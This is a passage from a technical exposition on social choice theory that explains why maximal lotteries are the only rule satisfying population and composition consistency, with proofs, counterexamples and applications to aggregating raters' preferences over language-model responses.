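| b over d | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| c over d | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Twenty raters per pool are enough to produce these margins. Two raters who agree on one pair and disagree on every other pair add 0.1 to the first pair's margin and nothing to the rest, so ten such pairs of raters can produce the margins in each column.

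Consider the lottery that gives a, b and c probability 1/3 each. Against any of those three, its wins and losses cancel, with or without cubing. Against d, its expected cubed margin in the first pool is

(0.027 − 0.008 − 0.008)/3 ≈ 0.0037.

The second pool gives the same total, because it only exchanges the roles of a and b. Since this number is positive, the lottery passes the cubed test in both pools, and it is in fact the only lottery that does. In the merged pool, the expected cubed margin against d is

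(0.000125 + 0.000125 − 0.008)/3 ≈ −0.0026.

The lottery that both pools agreed on now loses to d in the merged pool, so the cubed rule no longer selects it. The rule instead selects a with probability 64/73, d with probability 8/73 and c with probability 1/73. The probability of b falls from 1/3 in each pool to 0.

In each pool, the lottery passes because one large victory over d, 0.3, outweighs two defeats of 0.2 after cubing. Merging averages each pool's large victory with a defeat in the other pool, which leaves two small victories that are close to zero when cubed. The defeat of c by d is the same in both pools, so it keeps its full size. Without cubing, the lottery would lose to d by about 0.033 in each pool and in the merger, so neither pool would select it.

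The example needs a fourth response because, as Brandl and colleagues note, the cubed rule satisfies population consistency when there are at most three. If two pools' lotteries mix the same three responses in the same proportions, the second pool's margins are a constant multiple of the first's, and cubing keeps them in proportion.

Kreweras's original version, which uses only the direction of each majority, already fails with three alternatives. It selects the uniform lottery both for the five-rater pool and for the three raters whose rankings reverse the original cycle. When these eight raters merge, a ties with both b and c, while b beats c by five votes to three. The uniform lottery therefore loses to b, and Kreweras's version no longer selects it.

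Both variants use only the margin matrix, as do Copeland's rule and several others that fail. A rule can therefore fail even if it starts from numbers that add up when pools merge. Scoring rules and maximal lotteries also choose outcomes by linear inequalities in those numbers, so an outcome that satisfies the inequalities in both pools satisfies them in the merged pool. Any other payoff that isn't linear in votes, such as the log-odds of the win rate, can lead to the same kind of failure.

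### How often do common rules break an agreement?

The most detailed estimates concern instant runoff voting, the single-winner form of the single transferable vote. It eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, transfers those ballots to the voters' next choices, and repeats until someone has a majority. In *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, McCune and Wilson (2025) asked how often the ballots in a three-candidate election can be split into two parts so that a candidate who loses the full election wins both parts.

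One of their examples is the 2022 election for Senate District E in Alaska. Roselynn Cacy had the fewest first-place votes and was eliminated, and Cathy Giessel then beat Roger Holland by 7,883 votes to 5,953. Yet the ballots can be split into two parts so that Holland wins both. In one part, Cacy is eliminated first and Holland beats Giessel by 3,107 to 2,939. In the other, Giessel is eliminated first, most of her ballots pass to Holland, and he beats Cacy by 5,057 to 2,903. With a different split, Cacy wins both parts.

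The frequency depends heavily on how close the elections are. If every division of the voters among the six rankings is equally likely, McCune and Wilson calculate that 24.9% of large elections allow such a split. The figure rises to 56.8% when elections in which a candidate has a majority of first places are excluded. Such a candidate also has a majority in at least one part, so no rival can win both. When each voter picks a ranking at random, which produces very close elections, all 100,000 of their simulated elections allowed a split. In a model that produces mostly landslides, about 1.3% did.

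These figures measure how often a planner who can see every ballot could find a harmful split. They are a good measure of the manipulation that population consistency prevents, but they are much less relevant to a developer who merges two vendors' pools without choosing who belongs to which. A harmful split may exist in a quarter of elections and still be very unlikely to arise by accident. Earlier studies came closer to the developer's situation because, as McCune and Wilson explain, they mostly generated two separate elections and checked whether a shared winner lost after the merger.

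Similar estimates exist for other rules. *The reinforcement axiom under sequential positional rules* proves that every rule that eliminates candidates in rounds based on their points can violate the axiom, and estimates by simulation how often this happens. In *Are Condorcet procedures so bad according to the reinforcement axiom?*, Courtin, Mbih and Moyouwou (2014) study how often rules that follow Condorcet's principle violate it, to put Young and Levenglick's theorem into perspective.

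These Condorcet rules can break an agreement between two pools only when at least one pool has no Condorcet winner. If both pools have the same Condorcet winner, that response also wins every pairwise contest in the merged pool, so the rule still selects it. If they have different Condorcet winners, the rule selects a different response in each pool, so the pools do not agree.

If two pools were drawn independently from the model that Brandl and colleagues use in their 15-voter simulations, at least one would lack a Condorcet winner about 4% of the time with three alternatives and 65% with 50. These figures are upper limits on how often violations occur. Violations are probably much rarer, since the pools must also agree and the merger must then overturn their choice. With three candidate responses per prompt, a developer who uses a Condorcet rule such as ranked pairs would seldom see it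 differ from maximal lotteries in this respect. With 50, the limit is too high to offer much reassurance that violations are rare.

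## Why are maximal lotteries the only rule that is also composition-consistent?

Population consistency alone does not single out maximal lotteries, because scoring rules and random dictatorship also preserve the agreement of two pools. Maximal lotteries are the only rule that also satisfies composition consistency, which restricts what a rule may do when a developer adds a near-copy of an existing response.

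### Components and clones

Suppose the raters first compare only a and b, and half of them prefer each. The developer then adds b', a reworded version of b, and the raters rank all three:

| Share of raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | a over b' over b |
| 1/6 | a over b over b' |
| 1/2 | b over b' over a |

Every rater puts b and b' next to each other, so anyone who prefers a to b also prefers a to b', and vice versa. A set of responses with this property is a component, and its members are clones. Clones need not be equally good, and here two thirds of the raters prefer b to b'.

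Cloning consistency requires that adding clones of one response leave the probabilities of all other responses unchanged. If a rule assigns probability 1/2 to a when only a and b are available, it must still do so after b', a clone of b, is added. Nicolaus Tideman proposed the condition for voting rules in 1987, and Brandl and colleagues trace it to earlier work on decisions under ignorance, where it is called "deletion of repetitious states".

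Borda's rule violates composition-consistency. Suppose three of five raters prefer a to b, so a wins. If we add an alternative b' that everyone ranks directly below b, the Borda scores become 6 for a, 7 for b and 2 for b', so b wins, although no rater has changed their mind about a and b. A developer who wanted b to win could therefore add a slightly worse copy of it. Brandl and colleagues motivate the axiom with this kind of manipulation, just as they motivate population consistency with the planner who chooses how to split the raters.

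Cloning consistency places no restriction on how a rule divides probability among the clones themselves. Composition consistency, which Laffond, Lainé and Laslier introduced in 1996, adds one. The rule first chooses from a shortened list on which b alone represents the component. It then chooses from the component as if nothing else were available. If p is the first lottery and q the second, the combined lottery gives

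- each outside response x the probability p(x)
- each clone y the probability p(b)·q(y).

The rule must select exactly the lotteries that can arise this way. In symbols, f(R) = f(R|A') × f(R|B), where A' is the shortened list, B is the component, and × stands for the combination just described.

### Two rules on the same pool

Random dictatorship passes the weaker test. A new clone of b cannot change how many raters rank a first, so a keeps its probability. It fails the stronger one, as Brandl (2018), in *Zero-Sum Games in Social Choice and Game Theory*, shows with the pool above. On the shortened list, a and b each have probability 1/2. Inside the component, b has probability 2/3 and b' has 1/3. Composition consistency would therefore require 1/2 · 2/3 = 1/3 for b and 1/2 · 1/3 = 1/6 for b', but no rater ranks b' first:

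| Random dictatorship | a | b | b' |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it selects | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| What composition consistency requires of it | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

A defender of random dictatorship could reply that the raters who prefer b' to b all rank a first, so when one of them is drawn, the rule selects a and their opinion of the clones has no effect. Random dictatorship makes a single draw, whereas composition consistency treats the choice of a group and the choice within it as two separate draws. The disagreement is over whether raters who prefer a should still influence the choice between b and b'. If b and b' are two wordings of the same answer, it seems reasonable to count these raters' preferences between them, because some of the people they represent will receive that answer anyway.

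For maximal lotteries we need the margins. Response a ties with both others, and b beats b' by 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The conditions are:

- against a: 0 ≥ 0
- against b: −p(b')/3 ≥ 0
- against b': p(b)/3 ≥ 0

The second line forces p(b') = 0, and nothing else restricts the lottery, so the maximal lotteries are all mixtures of a and b. Composition consistency requires the same. On the shortened list, a and b tie, so every mixture of them is maximal. Within the component, the majority prefers b, so b gets all of the component's probability.

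The general proof that maximal lotteries satisfy the axiom is similar. Suppose p is maximal on the shortened list and q is maximal inside the component. Against an outside response, all clones have the same margin, so only their total probability matters, and p's expected margin is already nonnegative. Against a clone, the expected margin is p's expected margin over b on the shortened list plus p(b) times q's expected margin over that clone, and neither term is negative.

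For the converse, take a maximal lottery for the full list that gives the component some probability. Averaging its expected margins over the clones, weighted by their probabilities, cancels the contests among them, so the corresponding lottery for the shortened list is also maximal. This lottery gives b positive probability, so its expected margin over b is 0. The rest of the full lottery's margin over each clone, which comes from contests among the clones, must then be at least 0, so the split inside the component is maximal as well.

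This proof uses only the margins, so it still works when some raters put other responses between two paraphrases, as long as the paraphrases have equal margins against everything else. It also works if we cube the margins first. The cubed rule therefore satisfies composition consistency, but it fails population consistency. Random dictatorship does the opposite, so neither axiom implies the other.

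### Rules without lotteries cannot satisfy both

A deterministic rule selects one or more responses, and we can treat every mixture of the selected responses as acceptable. Brandl and Brandt prove that no such rule satisfies both population consistency and cloning consistency. Brandl and colleagues used composition consistency in their earlier proof, but noted that cloning consistency, which is weaker, was enough.

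The theorem applies to rules that meet a few background conditions, of which decisiveness matters most here. A decisive rule may select several outcomes for some profiles, but every profile must have others arbitrarily close to it for which the rule selects only one. This condition excludes the Pareto rule, even though that rule satisfies both axioms.

Cloning consistency first implies neutrality, meaning that the names of responses don't matter. If we give each response a clone with a new name and then delete the originals, each new response ends up with its original's probability.

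With two responses, a deterministic rule must then follow the majority. When a and b tie, neutrality forces the rule to select both. Suppose it also selected b in some pool where 60% of raters prefer a. By population consistency, it would then select b whenever the share of raters who prefer a is between 50% and 60%. Another background condition requires it to select a when all raters prefer a. Since it also selects a at a tie, population consistency requires it to select a at every share in between. The rule would therefore select both responses at every share from 50% to 60%, which violates decisiveness.

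When two of three responses form a component, cloning consistency lets us reduce the pool to a choice between the component and the third response. If a majority prefers the third response, the rule selects it alone. If a majority prefers the component, the rule does not select the third response. If there is a tie, the rule selects the third response and at least one member of the component.

Now consider six pools, writing abc for a rater who ranks a over b over c:

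| Pool | Raters | Why the rule selects both a and b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | abc, bca, cab | Renaming a to b, b to c and c to a gives the same pool, so all three responses win |
| 2 | acb, cba, bac | The same renaming gives the same pool |
| 3 | acb, bca | a ties with the component {b, c}, and b ties with the component {a, c} |
| 4 | abc, bac | Everyone prefers the component {a, b} to c, and swapping a and b gives the same pool |
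| 5 | acb, cab, bca, bac | b ties with the component {a, c}, and swapping a and c gives the same pool |
| 6 | three abc and two of each other ranking | Population consistency, applied to two ways of dividing the raters |

The sixth pool has thirteen raters. We can divide it into two copies of pool 1, two copies of pool 2 and one rater who ranks a over b over c. The rule selects a for each of these groups, so by population consistency it must also select a for all thirteen raters.

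For b, we divide the same raters differently:

- abc, bca, cab
- acb, bac
- abc, acb, bca, cba
- abc, bac, cab, cba

The first group is pool 1. In the second group, b ties with the component {a, c}. In the third and fourth, one response ties with a component whose two members can be swapped without changing the group, so all three responses win. The rule selects b for every group, so it must also select b for the merged thirteen raters, even though seven of them prefer a to b and seven prefer a to c.

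That result is odd, but it becomes a contradiction only when the six pools are merged with arbitrary weights. A profile over three responses consists of six shares that add up to 1, so the space of profiles has five dimensions. The six pools do not all lie in a space of fewer dimensions, so their mixtures fill a five-dimensional region. By population consistency, the rule selects both a and b everywhere in that region. At a profile in the region's interior, no sufficiently small change in the raters' shares produces a single winner, so the rule is not decisive.

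Maximal lotteries avoid this, as they did in the nine-rater example. They select only the uniform lottery for pool 1 and only a for the thirteen raters, so the chain of agreements that forces b into the outcome never starts.

### The uniqueness theorem

Population consistency and composition consistency are compatible when a rule may select lotteries. Brandl and colleagues showed in a 2016 paper that a rule satisfies both axioms if and only if it selects exactly the maximal lotteries for every profile. Brandl and Brandt later proved a version for pools with finitely many raters.

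The theorem again assumes decisiveness and some further background conditions, two of which, convexity and continuity, are used repeatedly in the proof. Convexity means that if a rule selects two lotteries, it also selects every mixture of them. Continuity means, roughly, that if a rule selects a lottery for pools ever closer to a given pool, it also selects that lottery for the given pool.

Brandl and colleagues point out that the axioms imply that the rule depends only on the margin matrix and selects Condorcet winners, so the theorem does not assume either property. This makes the result stronger, because it must also exclude rules such as random dictatorship and Borda's rule.

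We have already seen that maximal lotteries satisfy both axioms. For the other direction, let f be any rule that satisfies them. The proof first shows that f follows the majority when there are only two responses, then that it selects only maximal lotteries, and finally that it selects all of them.

### Two responses: majority rule

With only two responses, population consistency alone allows many rules, including one that gives each response a probability equal to its share of supporters. Composition consistency excludes that rule, but only because it also applies to pools with a third response.

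Suppose 60% of raters prefer a to b, and f selects a lottery that assigns probability λ to a, where 0 < λ < 1. If we add a third response c so that the 60% rank a over b over c and the other 40% rank c over b over a, then both {a, b} and {b, c} are components.

If we first treat a and b as a group, the choice between this group and c is a choice between two responses with a 60% majority, so f can assign probability λ to the group. The choice within the group is the original one, so a can receive a share λ of the group's probability, or λ². If we instead treat b and c as the group, a's probability in the three-response pool must be one that f also allows when only a and b are available. So f must select the lottery that assigns probability λ² to a in the original pool.

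Random dictatorship, for example, is not composition-consistent. Under random dictatorship, λ is 0.6, and composition consistency would require the rule to select 0.36 as well, but it selects only 0.6.

Repeating the step gives λ⁴, λ⁸ and so on, which approach 0, so by continuity f selects the lottery that puts probability 1 on b. The same argument with a and b swapped shows that f also selects the lottery that puts probability 1 on a. By convexity, a rule that selects one properly mixed lottery on two responses must therefore select every lottery on them.

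At an exact tie, f selects some lottery. By neutrality it also selects the mirror image, and by convexity it selects the even mixture of the two, so it selects every lottery. When all raters prefer a, f selects a. Merging a tied pool with a unanimous one can produce a majority for a of any size, and since f selects a in both pools, population consistency requires it to select a in the merged pool.

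For the tied pool, f selects every lottery. If f also selected some lottery p other than a when 60% prefer a, merging the two pools would make it select both a and p at every share between 50% and 60%. This contradicts decisiveness, so f selects a alone whenever a majority prefers it.

### Condorcet winners in nearly uniform pools

In the uniform profile, every possible ranking has the same share of raters. The next step shows that when a profile is close to uniform, f selects any response that beats or ties with each other response. Brandl and colleagues illustrate their proof with three responses, and their example with one choice of numbers becomes a pool of 60 raters:

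| Ranking | abc | acb | bac | bca | cab | cba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 raters | 12 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| First group | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Second group | 12 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Response a beats b by 31 votes to 29 and c by 32 to 28, so it is the Condorcet winner. Composition consistency applies to both groups but not directly to the pool, because the pool has no component.

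In the first group, b and c form a component that ties with a by 10 votes to 10. By the result for two responses, f allows every lottery at a tie, including the one that selects a with certainty, so f selects a by composition consistency. In the second group, a and b form a component that beats c by 22 votes to 18, and a beats b by 21 to 19, so f selects a here too. By population consistency, f then selects a for all 60 raters.

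With more responses, the same reduction works by induction on their number. Setting aside the groups in which a ties leaves a group in which a and b are clones. Dropping b gives a pool with one fewer response. The induction continues only if that pool is nearly uniform, so the starting pool must be nearly uniform too.

### A wrong lottery spreads over a whole region

Suppose f selects a lottery that is not maximal. Some response must then beat that lottery in expectation. For the five raters from the earlier example, the only maximal lottery gives a probability 3/5 and b and c 1/5 each. If f selects the uniform lottery instead, b beats it. Response b loses to a by 1/5 and beats c by 3/5, so its expected margin over the uniform lottery is (3/5 − 1/5)/3 = 2/15.

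Exchanging the names of a and c in the first pool gives a second pool of five raters. By neutrality, f selects the uniform lottery for this pool too, and by population consistency, for the merged pool of ten as well. In the merged pool, a ties with c, and b beats each of them by six votes to four. So b, which beat the uniform lottery on average in the first pool, is now a Condorcet winner, but f still selects the uniform lottery.

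If a lottery is not uniform, we first replace each response with clones in proportion to its probability. For example, responses with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 become three, two and one clones. We spread the raters' rankings evenly within each set of clones, so f can divide each response's probability equally among its clones. Composition consistency then gives each of the six clones probability 1/6. This works whenever the probabilities are rational. For irrational probabilities, Brandl and Brandt first show that any violation would produce another one with rational probabilities.

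We now merge the ten raters with a large uniform pool. All responses tie in the uniform pool, so the previous step and convexity imply that f selects every lottery for it. By population consistency, f still selects the uniform lottery for the merged pool, where b still beats a and c, though by smaller margins. (With longer lists, some unused response might still beat the new winner, so the proof merges one more pool to prevent this.) Because the merged pool is close to uniform, f must also select the lottery that always returns b.

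A decisive rule can still select two lotteries at an isolated profile, so the proof must show that f selects both throughout a region. To do that, it collects more pools for which f selects the uniform lottery.

Some of these are balanced pools, where each response's margins against the others add up to zero. With three responses, they either all tie or form a cycle with equal margins. A symmetric cycle stays the same when the responses are renamed cyclically, so by neutrality and convexity the rule returns the uniform lottery. The previous step gives the same result for a nearly uniform pool in which all responses tie. Mixtures of these two kinds of pool cover three of the five dimensions of profile space.

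The other two dimensions come from the pool in which b is the Condorcet winner and from its renamed versions in which a or c wins. Each gives one response a surplus of victories, which no mixture of balanced pools can do. By neutrality, f selects the uniform lottery for all three.

By population consistency, f selects the uniform lottery for every mixture of these pools. These mixtures fill a region with all five dimensions. Just inside this region, next to the pool where b wins, there is a small ball of profiles that are all nearly uniform and all have b as their Condorcet winner. Throughout this ball, f selects both the uniform lottery and b. This contradicts decisiveness, which requires f to select only one lottery for some profile in the ball, so f never selects a non-maximal lottery.

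This step relies mainly on population consistency, which makes the set of profiles for which a rule selects a given lottery convex. If a rule wrongly selects a lottery at a few suitably placed profiles, it must therefore also select that lottery at every profile between them. The cubed rule is not population-consistent, so it can satisfy composition consistency and select Condorcet winners while still selecting lotteries that lose under the plain margins.

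### Every maximal lottery must be included

We still have to show that f selects every maximal lottery. If a pool has only one maximal lottery, f must select it, because a rule always selects at least one lottery and f selects only maximal ones.

When a pool is tied, the proof approximates it by pools with a unique maximal lottery. Every lottery is maximal for the six raters from earlier, who form a three-rater cycle and its reverse. If we add a small share of raters who form the original cycle, the uniform lottery becomes the only maximal one, so f selects it. As the added share shrinks to zero, the pools converge to the original six raters, so by continuity f selects the uniform lottery for them too. The same argument, with added raters who rank a first, shows that f also selects the lottery that picks a with certainty.

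The same method works for any tied pool and any maximal lottery p with rational probabilities. If p gives positive probability to an odd number of responses, three or more, the proof adds a pool in which these responses form a cycle and the margin between neighbours i and j is proportional to 1/(p(i)·p(j)). With three responses, this is the earlier formula in reverse. On balance, raters in the added pool also prefer each response in the cycle to every response outside it. Because maximal lotteries satisfy population consistency, p stays maximal when we merge this pool with the original one, and it is the only maximal lottery if the added pool's share is small enough.

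Brandl and Brandt handle an even number of responses by splitting one of them into two tied clones, which makes the number odd. Composition consistency then implies the result for the original list. The set of maximal lotteries has corners with rational probabilities, and every other maximal lottery is a mixture of those corners. By convexity, f therefore includes every maximal lottery.

### Condorcet's principle instead of the splitting rule

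Readers who find the rule for dividing probability among clones too strong can use another characterisation of maximal lotteries by Brandl and colleagues, which combines population consistency, cloning consistency and Condorcet consistency (the formal name for Condorcet's principle). Random dictatorship satisfies the first two conditions but not Condorcet consistency.

In this version, Condorcet consistency replaces composition consistency in the first two steps of the proof. When there are only two responses, it already requires the majority's choice, and decisiveness and population consistency rule out any additional lottery. The rule also selects a Condorcet winner whenever one exists, so a separate argument for nearly uniform pools is no longer necessary.

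Cloning consistency is still enough to turn an uneven lottery into a uniform one. If the raters' rankings of a set of clones are evenly spread, renaming the clones leaves the pool unchanged. Averaging the selected lottery over all these renamings divides the clones' probability equally among them, and f also selects this average by convexity. The argument for spreading the wrong lottery over a region then continues as before.

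All three axioms are necessary. The cubed rule violates only population consistency. A rule that cubes the margins only when there are exactly three responses violates only cloning consistency, because adding a clone can change whether the margins are cubed.

Which version is more persuasive depends on what the reader already accepts. A reader who doubts that a narrow majority should decide everything will resist Condorcet consistency, because it gives all the probability to a response with 51% support in a two-way contest. The version with composition consistency reaches the same conclusion from a condition that doesn't involve majorities. To avoid that conclusion, the reader would have to reject either the condition on clones or one of the other assumptions. The separate-draws objection from the b and b' example is probably the most natural first objection.

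### Borda and Condorcet

Brandl and colleagues present their theorem as one possible resolution of a dispute between two eighteenth-century founders of social choice theory. The Chevalier de Borda proposed choosing by points, and the Marquis de Condorcet wanted pairwise majorities to decide. Later work linked population consistency to Borda's side, because of the earlier results on scoring rules. Composition consistency fits Condorcet's side better. Several rules that select Condorcet winners satisfy it, while Jean-François Laslier proved in 1996 that no scoring rule does if it also never selects a response when all raters prefer the same other response.

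For deterministic rules the two sides conflict, as the six-pool argument shows. Lotteries remove the conflict, and Brandl and colleagues compare this with Young and Levenglick's result for Kemeny's rule. That rule returns whole rankings, and strong versions of population consistency and Condorcet consistency characterise it. In both cases, allowing a richer kind of outcome lets one rule satisfy an axiom from each side.

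Maximal lotteries reconcile Borda's and Condorcet's axioms, but not their choices. When the Condorcet winner differs from the response with the most Borda points, maximal lotteries choose the Condorcet winner. They keep only Borda's guarantee about merging pools, and in its weaker form. The amount of randomness also follows Condorcet, who regarded a vote as undecided when no alternative wins every pairwise contest.

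## What does the uniqueness theorem assume?

The uniqueness theorem compares maximal lotteries only with rules that meet several background conditions, and it assumes an unlimited supply of possible responses. Without most of these assumptions, other rules also satisfy both axioms.

### From shares to numbers of raters

In the theorem that Brandl and colleagues proved in 2016, a profile records the fraction of raters who hold each ranking, so a pool of five and a pool of fifty with the same fractions count as one profile. This makes every rule homogeneous automatically. The 2016 versions of decisiveness and continuity also depend on arbitrarily close profiles, which exist because fractions can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. In a pool of five raters, the smallest possible change is one rater switching to another ranking.

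In June 2026, Brandl and Brandt transferred the theorem to pools with a finite number of raters, the standard model in social choice theory, so that readers could compare it more easily with other results. They also admitted irrational probabilities, which the 2016 paper had excluded. If a rule for finite pools is homogeneous, it gives the same answer to every pool with the same shares, so it also defines a rule on shares. Most of the earlier proof then carries over. (An updated online version of the 2016 paper corrects typos and minor issues in its appendix.)

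Not every rule on shares comes from a suitable rule on finite pools. Brandl and Brandt describe one that depends on the number of raters in the smallest pool with the given shares. If that number is divisible by three, the rule selects only the uniform lottery, and otherwise it selects every lottery. The rule is decisive in the 2016 sense because any shares have others arbitrarily close to them for which the number is divisible by three. But it selects every lottery for any pool of four or five raters, so adding a fifth rater to a pool of four never narrows the selection to a single lottery. The finite version therefore needs a stricter condition than decisiveness.

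### The conditions and the rules they exclude

That stricter condition, resolvability, requires that whenever a rule selects more than one lottery, there is some ranking that an additional rater could hold that would leave only one. Maximal lotteries satisfy a stronger property. A pool can have several maximal lotteries only if its number of raters is even, so adding a rater with any ranking leaves exactly one. Plurality does not have this stronger property, because if a and b tie with ten first places each, a new rater who ranks c first doesn't break the tie.

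Without resolvability, a rule could select every lottery for every pool, which would give a developer no guidance. Such a rule trivially satisfies population consistency. It also satisfies composition consistency, because we can build any lottery on the full list from a lottery on the shortened list and a split among the clones.

Faithfulness requires that if there is only one rater and two responses, and the rater prefers a to b, the rule must not select b alone. Nothing in the other background conditions or the two axioms implies that a high rank is better than a low one. Without faithfulness, a rule could reverse every rater's ranking and then select the maximal lotteries of the reversed pool. Suppose two raters rank a over b over c, two rank b over c over a, and one ranks a over c over b. The maximal lottery selects a, the Condorcet winner, but the reversed rule selects c, which loses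 to both other responses and which no rater ranks first.

Continuity limits the influence of small groups. Suppose we merge a small group with k copies of a large pool, and the rule selects only lottery p however large k is. The rule must then select p for the large pool alone, perhaps along with other lotteries. This excludes a rule that selects only the relative interior of the set of maximal lotteries, meaning the set without its edges. If a and b tie, that rule selects every lottery that gives both positive probability, but not the lottery that always picks a. If one rater who prefers a joins any number of copies of the tied pool, the rule selects only the lottery that always picks a. Continuity would then require the rule to select that lottery for the tied pool too.

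Without convexity, a rule could select only the maximal lotteries with rational probabilities, leaving out some of their mixtures. In a tie between a and b, this rule would allow a probability of 1/3 for a but not 1/√2. Brandl and colleagues had left open whether the theorem needs convexity. This example shows that it does for finite pools, but doesn't settle the question for the 2016 framework, where all probabilities are rational. The last two counterexamples hardly matter to a developer, since they differ from maximal lotteries only in ties.

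It is still unknown whether the theorem needs homogeneity. Brandl and Brandt report that it matters for only one half of the proof. If a rule meets the other conditions and selects only maximal lotteries, it must select all of them, even if it is not homogeneous. Any other rule that meets these conditions would therefore have to select a non-maximal lottery for some pool.

Two obvious candidates fail. The earlier rule, which selects maximal lotteries for pools of fewer than 100 raters and every lottery for larger pools, violates resolvability because adding a rater to a large pool never narrows the choice. Selecting every lottery when the number of raters is even, and maximal lotteries when it is odd, restores resolvability but violates population consistency. For example, if four raters prefer b to a, this rule selects every lottery, including a. It also selects a for a single rater who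 prefers a to b, but it selects only b when the two pools are merged.

In the finite model, the characterisation that uses Condorcet's principle doesn't need faithfulness, because the requirement to include a response that wins or ties every contest already establishes which end of a ranking is better. But it does require every selected lottery to be a mixture of selected lotteries with rational probabilities.

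### Why the theorem needs infinitely many responses

The theorem assumes an infinite set of possible responses, although raters only ever compare a finite list drawn from it. The proof repeatedly adds new clones, first to show that the responses' names don't matter and then to turn an uneven lottery into a uniform one. A lottery with probabilities 1/1000 and 999/1000 would need a thousand clones in total. If the set is finite, a pool may already rank every response in it, leaving none to add as clones.

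Brandl and colleagues had noted that the stock must contain at least four responses, because with three the cubed rule satisfies both axioms. Brandl and Brandt show that no finite number is enough for uniqueness in their model. For every finite stock of five or more responses, some rule satisfies both axioms and selects all maximal lotteries, but for some pools it also selects non-maximal ones with irrational probabilities. For every finite stock of four or more, another rule satisfies both axioms but leaves out some maximal lotteries for some pools.

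These constructions rely on changes made in 2026. The five-response example needs irrational probabilities, and the four-response example needs the new, weaker continuity condition. It is therefore unknown whether a finite stock would suffice in the 2016 framework. Brandl and Brandt add that, even with a finite stock, a rule that satisfies the axioms can select only approximately maximal lotteries. They do not prove this or quantify how close the approximation is.

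A language model with a length limit can produce only finitely many responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the words and word fragments from which a model builds text), there are about 10^470 possible responses of exactly 100 tokens. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to such a model, even with a larger vocabulary or a higher length limit.

The developer can still rely on maximal lotteries to satisfy both axioms for any number of responses. Only the claim that no other rule does so is in doubt, and the known exceptions are mild. The five-response rule always includes the maximal lotteries, so whenever it selects a single lottery, that lottery is maximal. By resolvability, adding one suitable rater is enough to make it select a single lottery. The four-response rule can leave out a maximal lottery only when a pool has more than one, which never happens with an odd number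 of raters.

A developer could also ignore the length limit when choosing a rule. There are infinitely many texts of finite length, so the theorem applies to any rule that is defined for every finite list of texts. The developer must then accept the axioms even for lists and pools that will never occur. For example, the proof spreads raters evenly over all possible orders of a set of clones, which takes at least 3,628,800 raters for ten clones.

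Requiring the axioms to hold in imaginary cases is reasonable if they are principles of fair aggregation. It is less persuasive if they are meant to stop a planner from splitting the raters or adding paraphrases, because a real planner can only use the raters and paraphrases that exist.

### Raters with gaps or cycles in their preferences

Both versions of the theorem assume that every rater ranks all responses strictly. Real raters may skip pairs, call two responses equally good, or prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. Maximal lotteries still satisfy both axioms in these cases, but Brandl and colleagues don't claim that maximal lotteries are still the only rule to do so, and neither do Brandl and Brandt.

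Uniqueness fails if individual raters may have cyclic preferences. The following rule is a counterexample, which is unpublished but easy to check. It counts a rater's comparison of x and y three times if some third response forms a cycle with them in that rater's own preferences, and once otherwise. It then computes the margins and solves the game as usual.

If every rater has a strict ranking, there are no such cycles and the rule selects the maximal lotteries. The rule satisfies population consistency because each rater's contribution to the margins doesn't depend on the other raters. It also satisfies composition consistency. A cycle of three responses can't contain exactly two clones, because both clones compare the same way with the third. The weights inside a component therefore depend only on the component, and the weight of a comparison with an outside response is the same for every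 clone. The background conditions also hold. In particular, the weights are odd, so a pool with an odd number of raters still has a unique lottery if each rater judges every pair.

Suppose two raters rank a over b over c, and a third prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. Under ordinary counting, a beats b by three votes to none and c by two to one, so the maximal lottery selects a. If the third rater's comparisons count three times, a beats b and b beats c by five votes to none, and c beats a by three to two. The lottery then gives a and c probability 5/11 each and b probability 1/11.

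Few developers would want a rule that gives inconsistent raters extra weight. They can exclude it by also requiring that the outcome depend only on the head-count margins, which restores uniqueness. This works because duplicating every rater in a pool makes all its head-count margins even, and some pool of strict rankings has exactly the same margins. The rule must treat the two pools alike, and the theorem already determines its choice for the strict one. For strict rankings, dependence on margins alone follows from the axioms, but it must be assumed separately when raters can have cyclic preferences.

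### Similar theorems about games

Maximal lotteries are optimal strategies in a zero-sum game, so it is natural to ask whether a theorem about games already implies the voting result. Brandl and Brandt (2019), in *Justifying optimal play via consistency*, studied such strategies, which they call maximin strategies, in all two-player zero-sum games. They use three axioms:

- Consequentialism: if two actions always have the same payoffs, a player may divide probability between them in any way, and adding such a duplicate changes nothing else.
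- Consistency: if the same pair of strategies is optimal in two games, each player's strategy stays optimal when a coin toss decides which game they play.
- Rationality: a player never chooses with certainty an action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does.

Any solution concept that satisfies all three axioms selects only maximin strategies. Unlike population consistency, the consistency axiom applies only if both players' strategies are the same in the two games. This restriction is needed because a strategy can be maximin in two games but not in a mixture of them. Suppose the first player's "bottom" action always pays 0. In one game, "top" pays 0 against left and 2 against right, and in the other it pays 2 against left and 0 against right. The worst case is 0 for either action, so bottom is a maximin strategy in both games. In an even mixture of the games, top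 always pays 1, so bottom is no longer optimal. Consistency doesn't apply here because the opponent's best action is left in one game and right in the other. In the games behind maximal lotteries, both players have the same optimal strategies, so population consistency needs no condition on the opponent's strategy.

Brandl and Brandt (2024) extended the approach to games with any fixed number of players, showing that Nash equilibrium is the only solution concept that satisfies versions of the three axioms and selects at least one combination of strategies in every game. An earlier version, *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (Brandl and Brandt, 2023), also shows that concepts that approximately satisfy the axioms and treat renamed actions suitably select only approximate equilibria. This holds even within the class of two-player zero-sum games. The 2016 and 2026 voting papers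 contain no comparable result for rules that nearly satisfy their axioms.

Consistency alone does not guarantee uniqueness in games either. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025) notes that logit quantal response equilibrium, in which players make mistakes but choose better actions more often, satisfies consistency but violates consequentialism. Two equally good actions each have probability 1/2, but duplicating one gives all three probability 1/3. Uniqueness also depends on what counts as an outcome. According to *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026), if players can coordinate their random choices, Nash equilibrium, correlated equilibrium and coarse correlated equilibrium all satisfy the 2024 axioms.

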